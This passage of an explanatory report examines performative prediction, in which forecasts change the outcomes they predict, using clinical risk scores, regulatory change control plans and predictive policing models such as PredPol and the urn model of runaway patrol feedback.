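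The random forecasts are stable to within a tiny margin, because no single forecast would have had a lower loss on the data they produced. But they leave a third of the patients untreated for no medical reason. Always forecasting 20% has a lower loss and leads to better care, but it is not stable because a developer who retrained on the resulting data would switch to 15%, and doctors would stop treating patients.

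A better treatment would not help much either. If a new drug cut the risk to 5%, random forecasts around the cutoff would match outcomes on average when doctors treated 40% of the patients. At that point, 20% of the group would still have the complication, compared with 5% if doctors treated everyone.

### Calibration whatever the response

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if a slight change in a forecast can abruptly change how people respond. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 20% of the cases with a forecast of 20%. The theorem covers a stronger property, multicalibration, which also requires forecasts to pass a list of further tests, such as matching outcomes among patients over 65. He assumes that the forecast for a case can change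 its outcome but not its recorded description.

One method that achieves this, called K29, takes patients one at a time. For each forecast it could give a new patient, it adds up its past errors, with more weight on similar patients and similar forecasts. The total is positive if past forecasts in such cases were too low and negative if they were too high. The method chooses a forecast for which the total is zero. If there is none, it chooses 1 when the totals are all positive and 0 when they are all negative. It then records the outcome and moves on to the next patient. At the end, the developer keeps every version of the forecasting rule and picks one at random for each new patient.

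Perdomo also gives an upper limit on the remaining error. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, it is about 0.21 after 10,000 cases and 0.02 after a million. The error on each test is an average over all patients, so if patients over 65 are a tenth of the total, forecasts for them could still be off by 20 percentage points on average under a limit of 0.02. Actual errors may be much smaller.

The method learns from deployed forecasts, so each of those million cases is a person who received a forecast and whose doctor may have acted on it. The theorem is so general because the forecaster does not need to know R in advance, but for the same reason it gives no way to calibrate the forecasts before release.

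Calibrated forecasts can also be of very little use. Perdomo constructed a case in which they explain none of the variance in outcomes, so they don't help identify which cases will have the event. The event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average, since the event happens about half the time, but the loss is 0.25, as bad as for any forecast in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01.

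Always forecasting 100% would have the same low loss, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is an illness, these two forecasts are equally accurate but have opposite effects on patients. Accuracy therefore can't be the only standard for a forecast that people act on.

Another weakness of the guarantee is that it covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The complication rate is 30% among patients with a forecast of 19.9% and 15% among those with a forecast of 20.1%, so anyone who compared the two groups would not call the forecasts calibrated. The doctors in the example make the same comparison whenever they apply the cutoff.

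### Finding a single stable model

Many developers would rather deploy one model than choose among several at random. Ordinary retraining finds a single stable model when feedback is weak enough that the ratio in Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition is below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding such a model is PPAD-hard when the ratio is just above 1.

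PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take impossibly long. Imagine a huge network of one-way roads where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. If you start at a junction with a road out but none in and follow the roads, you must eventually reach a dead end, but you might have to pass through more junctions than a computer could ever visit. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own, is one such problem. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all games, and researchers generally doubt that one exists.

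The hardness result holds even for a squared loss and a straight-line response, with each parameter confined to a range. If the developer accepts an error of 0.001, hard cases exist at a ratio of about 1.07, even when the developer knows exactly how people will respond. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a second result without any assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would turn it into, the number of retrainings it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

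These are worst cases, and many real problems may be much easier. When doctors went from treating nobody at a forecast of 19% to treating everybody at 21%, the ratio was 7.5, but ten trials were enough because the developer had only one number to find.

### Stable mixtures and their cost

Random mixtures of models avoid the difficulty. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) showed that many ordinary learning methods produce stable mixtures however people respond. The method must have "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss becomes nearly as low as that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A developer can then get a nearly stable mixture by picking at random among all the models the method has deployed.

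Retraining on all past data, not just the latest batch, has this property for many loss functions. Suppose that, with the 20% cutoff, a developer first forecasts 30% and then always forecasts the average outcome so far. The next seven forecasts are 15%, 22.5%, 20%, 18.75%, 21%, 20% and 19.3%. The forecasts approach 20%, but doctors continue to treat everyone in two rounds out of every three and nobody in the other. A developer who watched only the forecasts would miss these large changes in treatment.

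The result extends to several companies whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier guarantees required each company's ratio to be small, and smaller still as the number of companies grew. Four companies with a ratio of 0.5 each would not meet that requirement. Under the new result, it is enough for each company to use a no-regret method.

The guarantee for mixtures requires a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. Farina and Perdomo give an example of a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25. Neural network training losses are generally not convex in the weights, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to chatbots or most large recommenders.

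Their paper on minimal deployments also covers how many models, each with d parameters, a developer has to release to find a stable mixture. A mixture is stable to within ε if no single model could improve on it by more than ε on the mixture's own data. The paper's algorithm deploys a model and uses the resulting data to find which direction of change in the parameters would reduce the loss. It then discards the part of the parameter space on the other side and deploys a model from what remains. After enough of these cuts, it calculates how often to use each deployed model.

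This takes about d log(1/ε) deployments, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is at most about 1/d. For a model with 1,000 parameters and an ε of 0.001, the formula gives

1,000 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10,000 deployments

At 40 deployments a year, a platform would need 250 years to reach the roughly 10,000 deployments the algorithm requires. By the same rough count, simple gradient descent could need a million. Data are less of an obstacle, because the first algorithm needs about a million cases per deployment, and a platform that records hundreds of thousands a day would have that many within days.

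Current models have far more than a thousand parameters, but the number of parameters may overstate the problem. If people respond only to a few features of a model, a developer who knew which ones could search a much smaller space. The lower bound comes from specially constructed cases, and nobody has shown that real users behave the way those cases assume.

When the ratio is 1 or less, the developer can also average the parameters of the models in the mixture that this algorithm finds, and the resulting single model is still stable. Averaging would fail with the treatment cutoff. The average of forecasts just above and just below 20% falls on one side of it, so doctors would treat everyone or no one.

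### Forecasting before release

Morgenstern's argument is about forecasts that people see and act on. A developer can forecast privately what a system will do after release. In the cutoff example, no forecast shown to the doctors is right, but someone who knows the untreated risk, the effect of the treatment and the doctors' rule can predict the entire alternation between 30% and 15% before the first patient arrives. A system's effects can therefore be predictable even when no public forecast of them would be correct.

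However, the developer has to know the response. A trial could establish that the treatment halves the risk, and a survey or simulation might show roughly where doctors put their cutoff. Without such evidence, a developer can still use the theorems to predict that a suitable learning method will eventually make forecasts agree with outcomes on average, but the results for patients could be very different. With random forecasts around the cutoff, doctors would treat two thirds of patients if the treatment halved the risk and 40% if it cut the risk to 5%.

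Most of these results also assume that the distribution map stays fixed, which seems unlikely over thousands of deployments. Treatments improve and the mix of patients changes. Doctors who noticed that similar patients were randomly getting forecasts of either 19.9% or 20.1% might move their cutoff or stop using the forecasts.

Farina and Perdomo also have a version without this assumption, in which the data can depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. It guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that arose. *Predictions as statements and decisions* explains that such comparisons are hard to interpret when a forecaster's decisions affect later events, because a rival's decisions would have led to different data, and a fair comparison would use that data. In the example of the viewer with the fading attention span, a recommender that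 had chosen better videos from the start would have had a more attentive viewer, but a comparison made afterwards would test it on a viewer whose attention span the deployed recommender had already shortened.

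## Clinical risk scores that change treatment

Hospitals buy risk scores so that doctors will act on them. When the treatment prevents the predicted outcome, it creates a self-negating loop, and the score looks less accurate than it did in testing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Doctors who see the warning give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure may never fall.

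Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of low blood pressure, which is correct if they get only the usual care. Doctors treat 80 of them, and the treatment halves the risk. Sixteen of the treated patients and eight of the others develop low blood pressure, so an audit finds 24 cases instead of the predicted 40. A developer who retrains on these records gets a model that gives similar patients a risk of 24%. Their risk without the treatment is still 40%, and if doctors rely on the new figure, some patients may miss a treatment they need.

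Let r be the risk under usual care, a the share of patients whom doctors treat because of the warning, and e the fraction by which treatment reduces the risk. The risk in the new records is then

r(1 − ae)

or 0.40 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.24 in the example. A group with a true risk of 24% and no extra treatment would have the same outcomes. To recover r, a hospital needs a record of whom doctors treated because of the warning, and an estimate of how well the treatment works, which usually requires a trial.

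### Retraining in simulated intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of how much accuracy models can lose when doctors act on their predictions. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days after admission. They then simulated doctors acting on the predictions, varying how often the doctors followed them and how well the interventions worked.

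Each model's alarm threshold was set to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome. The measure of interest was specificity, the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raised no alarm.

| What the simulated hospital did | Loss |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | 9–39% of specificity |
| Used a kidney injury model, then built a new model to predict death | 8–15% of specificity |
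| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

Interventions save some of the sickest patients, so severe illness and death go together less often in the new records. A model trained on those records has to raise more alarms to catch the same share of deaths. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, the number of false alarms would double. A hospital can have this problem even with its first mortality model if it already uses a kidney injury model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, which changes the records the mortality model learns from.

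A developer could have forecast the direction of these losses, but their size is much harder to forecast. The loss from a single retraining varied more than fourfold. Vaid and colleagues also point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how closely doctors will follow a model or how well the interventions will work. The researchers found no updating method that worked everywhere. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital and that hospitals record how and when predictions influence care.

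Retraining can also work well. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used real hospital data to study a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a version with fixed weights set off their monitoring alarm, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The pandemic was an outside change, the kind that retraining handles best.

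Feedback can also shift errors in the opposite direction. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes work by Adam and colleagues in which false positives increased when people relied too heavily on a model that was later retrained on cases it had classified. This could happen if doctors record the model's suggested diagnosis whether or not it is correct. A forecaster therefore has to know whether a prediction mainly changes the treatment or the recorded diagnosis.

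Much of the later research has produced theory, monitoring methods and study designs, but in 2025 Balcarcel and colleagues still found little evidence or guidance on how to update clinical models safely.

### Accurate predictions, worse outcomes

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients without any fall in accuracy that would give a hospital a reason to investigate. In the paper's example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and stops treating the patients with the worst forecasts. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients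 who benefited most.

They measure accuracy with the AUC. For survival, this is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy makes no difference to six-month survival for slow-growing tumours but raises it from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. The table compares this case with one in which a model classifies 100 patients as being at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors start giving them a preventive drug that halves that risk.

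| | Who is treated | Outcome per 100 patients in each group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, before the model | Everyone | 60 slow-tumour and 40 fast-tumour patients survive | 0.60 |
| Radiotherapy, after | Slow-tumour patients | 60 and 20 survive | 0.71 |
| Heart drug, before the model | Nobody | 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients have a heart attack | 0.70 |
| Heart drug, after | High-risk patients | 20 and 10 have a heart attack | 0.60 |

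Using the radiotherapy model leads to 20 more deaths within six months, yet its AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. The heart model prevents 20 heart attacks, which makes the groups' outcomes more similar and lowers its AUC. A hospital that kept models with a rising AUC and withdrew those with a falling one would therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one.

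The proof covers a simple setting in which a model divides patients into two groups of fixed size, and doctors who previously treated everyone or no one now treat only one group. If they reserve treatment for patients with a good forecast, and treatment makes neither group worse off, the AUC cannot fall. But patients are harmed if doctors withdraw treatment that would have helped them. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so the paper does not show how common such models are in hospitals. Some real scores do have a similar purpose, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

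Calibration reveals that something has changed better than the AUC does. The radiotherapy model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The heart model has a gap of the same size, with a forecast heart attack rate of 40% and an actual rate of 20%. A hospital has to consider whether it wants the predicted outcome, and rule out other causes, before it can tell whether the gap is good or bad.

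van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, its use made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. This is compatible with the earlier forecast of 21.4% that came true after doctors responded to it, because that forecast was wrong for the untreated patients in the old records.

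Retraining can entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a chance of at least 10%. The transplant patients die without ECMO, and after retraining on their deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no records of transplant patients who received it.

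### Monitoring when doctors intervene

Patients who did not receive the extra treatment give some evidence of the risk without it. In the blood pressure example, eight of the 20 untreated patients had the outcome, which gives the correct risk of 40%. Hospitals that monitor patients at many risk levels can use inverse propensity weighting, which counts each untreated patient more heavily if few similar patients went untreated. In this example, each of the 20 would count as five patients, giving 40 expected cases among the 100 without the extra treatment.

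The calculation is right only if the untreated patients resemble the treated ones. If doctors skipped treatment for those who looked healthiest, perhaps only four of the 20 would have low blood pressure, and the estimate would be 20%. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper gives two conditions under which a hospital can still detect a change by following untreated patients. The first is that the records contain everything that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. The second is that any unrecorded reasons for the doctor's decision distort the untreated group by the same amount over time, so a change in the estimated risk is real even though the estimate itself may be wrong.

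Changes in risk are harder to detect when doctors place high trust in a model. If they treat nearly every patient above a 50% risk, few untreated high-risk patients remain to be monitored. In the 2022 simulations, heavy reliance on the model substantially delayed detection when risk had changed most among high-risk patients, but had little effect when the change was spread symmetrically across risk levels. Power to detect a change also fell by 30% in a worst case where doctors began to rely on unrecorded signs just as the model's accuracy declined.

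*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors could schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or schedule none. Each procedure used one of three definitions of acceptable performance and data from either ordinary care or randomised follow-up. A seventh, naive procedure, which ignored how doctors responded to the predictions, was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline in performance and sometimes among the slowest.

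Among the approaches that allowed for treatment, checking whether the model's forecasts were too extreme for any group of patients was consistently the most powerful. This check does not need weights or a preliminary period to learn doctors' habits. But with data from ordinary care, it still requires a record of the factors that influence both treatment and outcome. Randomising who gets a follow-up appointment removes that requirement, but it sped up detection only when the change affected patients who got one, because ordinary care already supplied plenty of data on patients who did not.

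Another option is to compare patients just above the treatment cutoff with similar patients just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) takes this approach and allows for a model or cutoff that changes during the study. The approach assumes that nobody adjusts a patient's data to get them over the cutoff.

Gower-Winter and Krempl calculate how many patients a hospital would need if it randomly assigned predictions to test whether they affect outcomes. If the outcome occurs in 30% of patients assigned one prediction and 15% of those assigned the other, their formula gives about 60 patients per group. It gives about 6,600 per group if the rates are 10% and 9%. With these minimum numbers, a test would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many patients, so small effects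 can go unnoticed in a single hospital for years.

| Method | What the hospital needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow untreated patients | Recorded reasons for treatment, or a constant bias in who goes untreated | Few untreated patients at high risk |
| Weight untreated patients | Recorded reasons and a period to learn doctors' habits | Habits change |
| Check for extreme forecasts | Recorded reasons, or randomised treatment | An alarm may reflect an old error in a small group |
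| Compare patients around the cutoff | A cutoff that affects treatment | Little evidence about patients far from it |
| Withhold the score at random | A holdout group | Some patients may lose a benefit |

### The ethics of withholding a score

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues discuss keeping a holdout group of patients whose doctors never see the score (*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, 2024). These doctors still use their own judgement and can give all the usual treatments. Developers then retrain the model on this group alone, so it continues to estimate risk under ordinary care.

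A doctor who has a useful score is normally expected to use it, so withholding it puts future patients' interests ahead of the current patient's. But having no holdout group can also cause harm. Suppose 10,000 patients a year have the 40% risk of low blood pressure from the earlier example, and that without the score doctors would give none of them the extra treatment. Withholding the score from 500 patients would cause about 80 additional cases a year. Retraining without a holdout group would cause about 200 additional cases if it lowered the risk estimates enough for doctors to treat 70% of patients instead of 80%. In this example, the holdout group causes less harm if it prevents a fall of more than about four percentage points in the treatment rate.

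The comparison would be different for an outcome such as death, or for a score that doctors rely on more. Chislett and colleagues conclude that even a patient's consent may not justify withholding a score when the likely harm is more than minimal.

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the patients whose risk scores are withheld so that the model can be retrained. A random sample of patients gives the best data, but asking for consent would probably make the sample unrepresentative. Using volunteers gives patients more control over their care, but groups that volunteer more often would bear more of the risk, and the retrained model might be less accurate for other groups. Choosing whole hospitals at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes care depend on where a patient lives. Chislett and colleagues favour unbiased sampling for accuracy and fairness, although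 they acknowledge that withholding a score may ethically require consent. How many patients each method needs remains an open problem.

The ethical objection is weaker before anyone has shown that the score helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some caregivers get access to the model and researchers compare patient outcomes between the two groups. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that this is the best test, but warn that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

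Hospitals sometimes settle for indirect evidence of a model's accuracy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports so that staff can compare them with an imaging model's output. These diagnoses may contain errors. They can help staff check whether a tumour was visible on a scan, but they can't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

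### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, many clinical models count as medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Changes after approval generally require another submission. In 2019, the FDA proposed an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes before the first sale.

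The guidance in force in 2026 is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the methods must include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can release the changes described in the plan without a new marketing submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require one. The guidance covers all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo review for new types of lower-risk device, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices.

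Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, has already used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the update could not perform worse than the original in patient subgroups.

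Most makers do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. For 2025, the software vendor IntuitionLabs, citing a consultancy, reports plans for 10.2% of new clearances, though the two counts may not be comparable. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues also found low use and called it a "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

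The concentration in radiology probably limits the feedback problem for now, because a model that looks for a disease already visible on a scan cannot prevent that disease by flagging it. A forecast of next week's complications can lead to treatment that prevents them, so ordinary acceptance criteria could be misleading for models that make such forecasts. If a plan required an AUC of at least 0.65 on recent records, the harmful radiotherapy model would pass with 0.71 and the useful heart model would fail with 0.60. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make a similar criticism of the FDA's earlier principles for these plans, which they say focus mostly on predictive performance. A maker could reduce the problem by testing updates on a holdout group or by measuring patient outcomes.

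A plan also limits only the maker's changes to the software. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning* (2026), a law article, distinguishes changes to an AI system from changes in the setting around a fixed one, and calls current monitoring inadequate. In the blood pressure example, suppose doctors tire of the warnings and the share of patients they treat falls from 80% to 40%. Cases per 100 patients then rise from 24 to 32. The maker has changed nothing, so the plan does not apply. The model would look more accurate in an audit, because 32 is closer to its forecast of 40.

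To detect this, a hospital would have to track treatment rates and outcomes as well as accuracy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. US and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor routinely.

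## Police patrol predictions that shape crime records

A patrol forecast can look more accurate once police act on it. Software trained on crime records picks out the places with the most recorded crime, and police send extra patrols there. The officers find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, such as drug possession, and these enter the data for the next forecast. Patrols can also deter crime, which reduces recorded crime, so the net effect on the records has to be measured.

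### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what the commercial program PredPol would do with drug crime records from Oakland, California. PredPol divides a city into small boxes and flags those with the highest predicted crime rate:

predicted rate = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ωs) over past crimes in the box

Here μ is the box's background rate and s is the number of days since each recorded crime. θ sets how much each crime adds to the prediction, and ω sets how fast that addition fades. With ω = 0.1, the addition halves about every seven days. A crime counts the same whether a victim reported it or an extra patrol came across it.

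To find out how far the records differed from actual drug use, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents matching Oakland's census data, and estimated their drug use from a 2011 national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. Under its predictions, police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar.

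That disparity came from the existing records, without a feedback loop. To simulate the loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in each flagged place by 20% and fed the added crimes into later forecasts. The predicted gap between flagged places and the rest then grew. Because they assumed the 20% increase, the simulation doesn't show how much extra crime real patrols would have found.

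The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the study used no predictions from a real deployment. Another objection is that most patrol software uses crimes reported by the public, such as burglary, rather than drug arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply to critics of the study, explains that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest. But these were still reports of drug crime, which police have far more discretion to look for than burglary.

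### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a mathematical model with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
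3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose districts A and B each start with one record, and the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on any visit to either. We can ignore days without a discovery because they leave the urn unchanged. The first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, A has two of the three records, and the next discovery is in A with probability ⅔. The probability that both are in A is therefore ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The probability that both are in B is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one in each.

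After three discoveries, the four possible splits are equally likely. After 98 discoveries, A is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 99 of the 100 records. In the long run, its share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one of the two identical districts ends up with at least 90% of the patrols.

Three short runs, using a random number to choose the district for each discovery, came out as follows.

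| Run | Where the discoveries were | A's share of records after four | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A B A A A A A | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | B A B A A B B B | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | B B B B B B B B | 17% | 10% |

Eight discoveries in a row in a given district happen one time in nine, so the third run is weaker evidence than it seems that B has more crime. Because the process is path-dependent, even a forecaster who knows every rule and both crime rates can give only a probability distribution for the final share.

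The forecast improves as records accumulate. In the first run, A has eight of the ten records, so its expected long-run share is 80%, with a typical error of 12 percentage points. If A had 80 of 100 records, the typical error would be 4 points. But at a 10% discovery rate, one officer would need more than two and a half years to collect 100 records.

Each district's long-run share of records is also easier to forecast when the police force starts with many records. If each district starts with 50, its long-run share will probably be within about 5 points of 50%. If past policing has produced 60 records in one district and 40 in the other, the first district's share will probably stay close to 60% even though the crime rates are equal, so a forecaster can predict that the old bias will persist.

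### When one district has more crime

Ensign and colleagues proved that in their urn model of patrol allocation, if one of two districts has even a slightly higher crime rate, its share of patrols approaches 100%. With rates of 11% and 10%, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give the first district 52% of them, but in the model it eventually gets almost all of them.

The proof doesn't say how long this takes. Ignoring chance, and starting from one record each, the numbers of records a and b in the two districts follow

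b = a^(rate in B ÷ rate in A)

If the rates are 20% and 10%, the first district reaches 90% of patrols after about 480 days. If they are 11% and 10%, with one officer, the district takes about 79 years to reach two thirds of patrols and nearly 900 million years to reach 90%. Over any period that matters to a city, early luck and the starting records would influence patrols far more than such a small difference in crime.

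Other rules for assigning patrols can commit them to one district much faster. The urn sends patrols in proportion to past records, whereas PredPol flags only the top-ranked boxes. Suppose the officer always visits the district with more records and tosses a coin when the records are equal. The first crime discovered then determines every later visit, and the district with 11% crime has only a 52% chance of receiving them all. PredPol's choices should be less permanent because it ranks many boxes and gives older crimes less weight.

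### Discounting the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives discoveries less weight in districts that police visit more often. With two districts, a discovery enters the records with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

Suppose A gets 80% of patrols and both crime rates are 10%. On an average day, A produces 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 discoveries and B produces 0.02. The correction keeps a fifth of A's discoveries and four fifths of B's, so each adds 0.016 records a day. Because these additions are equal, the shares move back towards 50%. If A's crime rate is 11%, A adds 10% more records than B whatever the current patrol shares, and its share approaches the correct 52%.

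The method changes only the data that go into the forecasting program, so a police force could use it without access to the program's code. It requires data on how often officers visited each district, and it assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both. If officers search people more aggressively in A, the method still counts the extra finds as extra crime. Correcting an old bias can also be slow. If the records start at 80 in A and 20 in B, bringing A's share down to 55% would take about 500 more records.

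Residents' reports also help because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports can weaken the runaway effect but cannot fully remove it without the correction. The table applies their model to districts with crime rates of 11% and 10%, assuming that residents' reports match those rates.

| Weight on officers' discoveries | Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 11% district |
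|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |
| 99% | 1% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | Approaches 100% |

Even a modest weight on reports makes the long-run outcome a single predictable figure. If crime rates are equal, that figure is a 50% share for any weight on reports, whereas with discoveries alone the shares could have ended up at any value.

This depends on residents of both districts being equally willing to call the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, using survey data on how often victims in each district report crimes. Predicted hot spots moved from some high-crime districts with little reporting to districts with more reporting and, in some cases, less crime. If two districts have equal crime but victims report 60% of it in one and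 30% in the other, allocating patrols in proportion to a forecast based only on reports would give the first district two thirds of them.

### Baltimore over 300 days

The same loop can arise without commercial software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers where recorded crime is densest, and found feedback in both.

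On the first day, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in four of the eight settings. By the last day, a hot-spot method that used a year of records was best in six. A first-day test would therefore not have reliably shown which method would be ahead ten months later, although PredPol had the best average over the whole period in seven settings.

PredPol was also usually the fairest between Black and White neighbourhoods on average, but Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster, which could reverse the ranking in a longer run. Whether its bias grew fastest depends on the measure. Judged by each group's average share of police, a hot-spot method that used one month of records changed fastest in five of the eight settings. In some settings patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland, so knowing that a feedback loop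 exists is not enough to forecast which residents it will affect.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) found that feedback loops could arise in simulations even when the crime data were completely random, and they blamed the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues object that the simulated police could patrol only ten areas, so limited resources might explain the concentration of patrols.

### The Los Angeles field trial

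*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm PredPol used. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day's boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which.

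The analysis covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days across the three divisions. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either in whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). There were about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but the algorithm had also chosen boxes with more crime. Arrests per crime on algorithm days were about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and lower in the third.

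The trial could have detected a large enough immediate change in whom officers arrested. Johnson, McKenzie and Wong (2024), in *Predictive Policing*, argue that it may have missed a change because the numbers were small. In the Foothill division, arrests of Black people were 4.5 times as high on algorithm days as on other days, compared with 1.6 times for Latinos and 1.9 times for White people, but few of those arrested there were Black.

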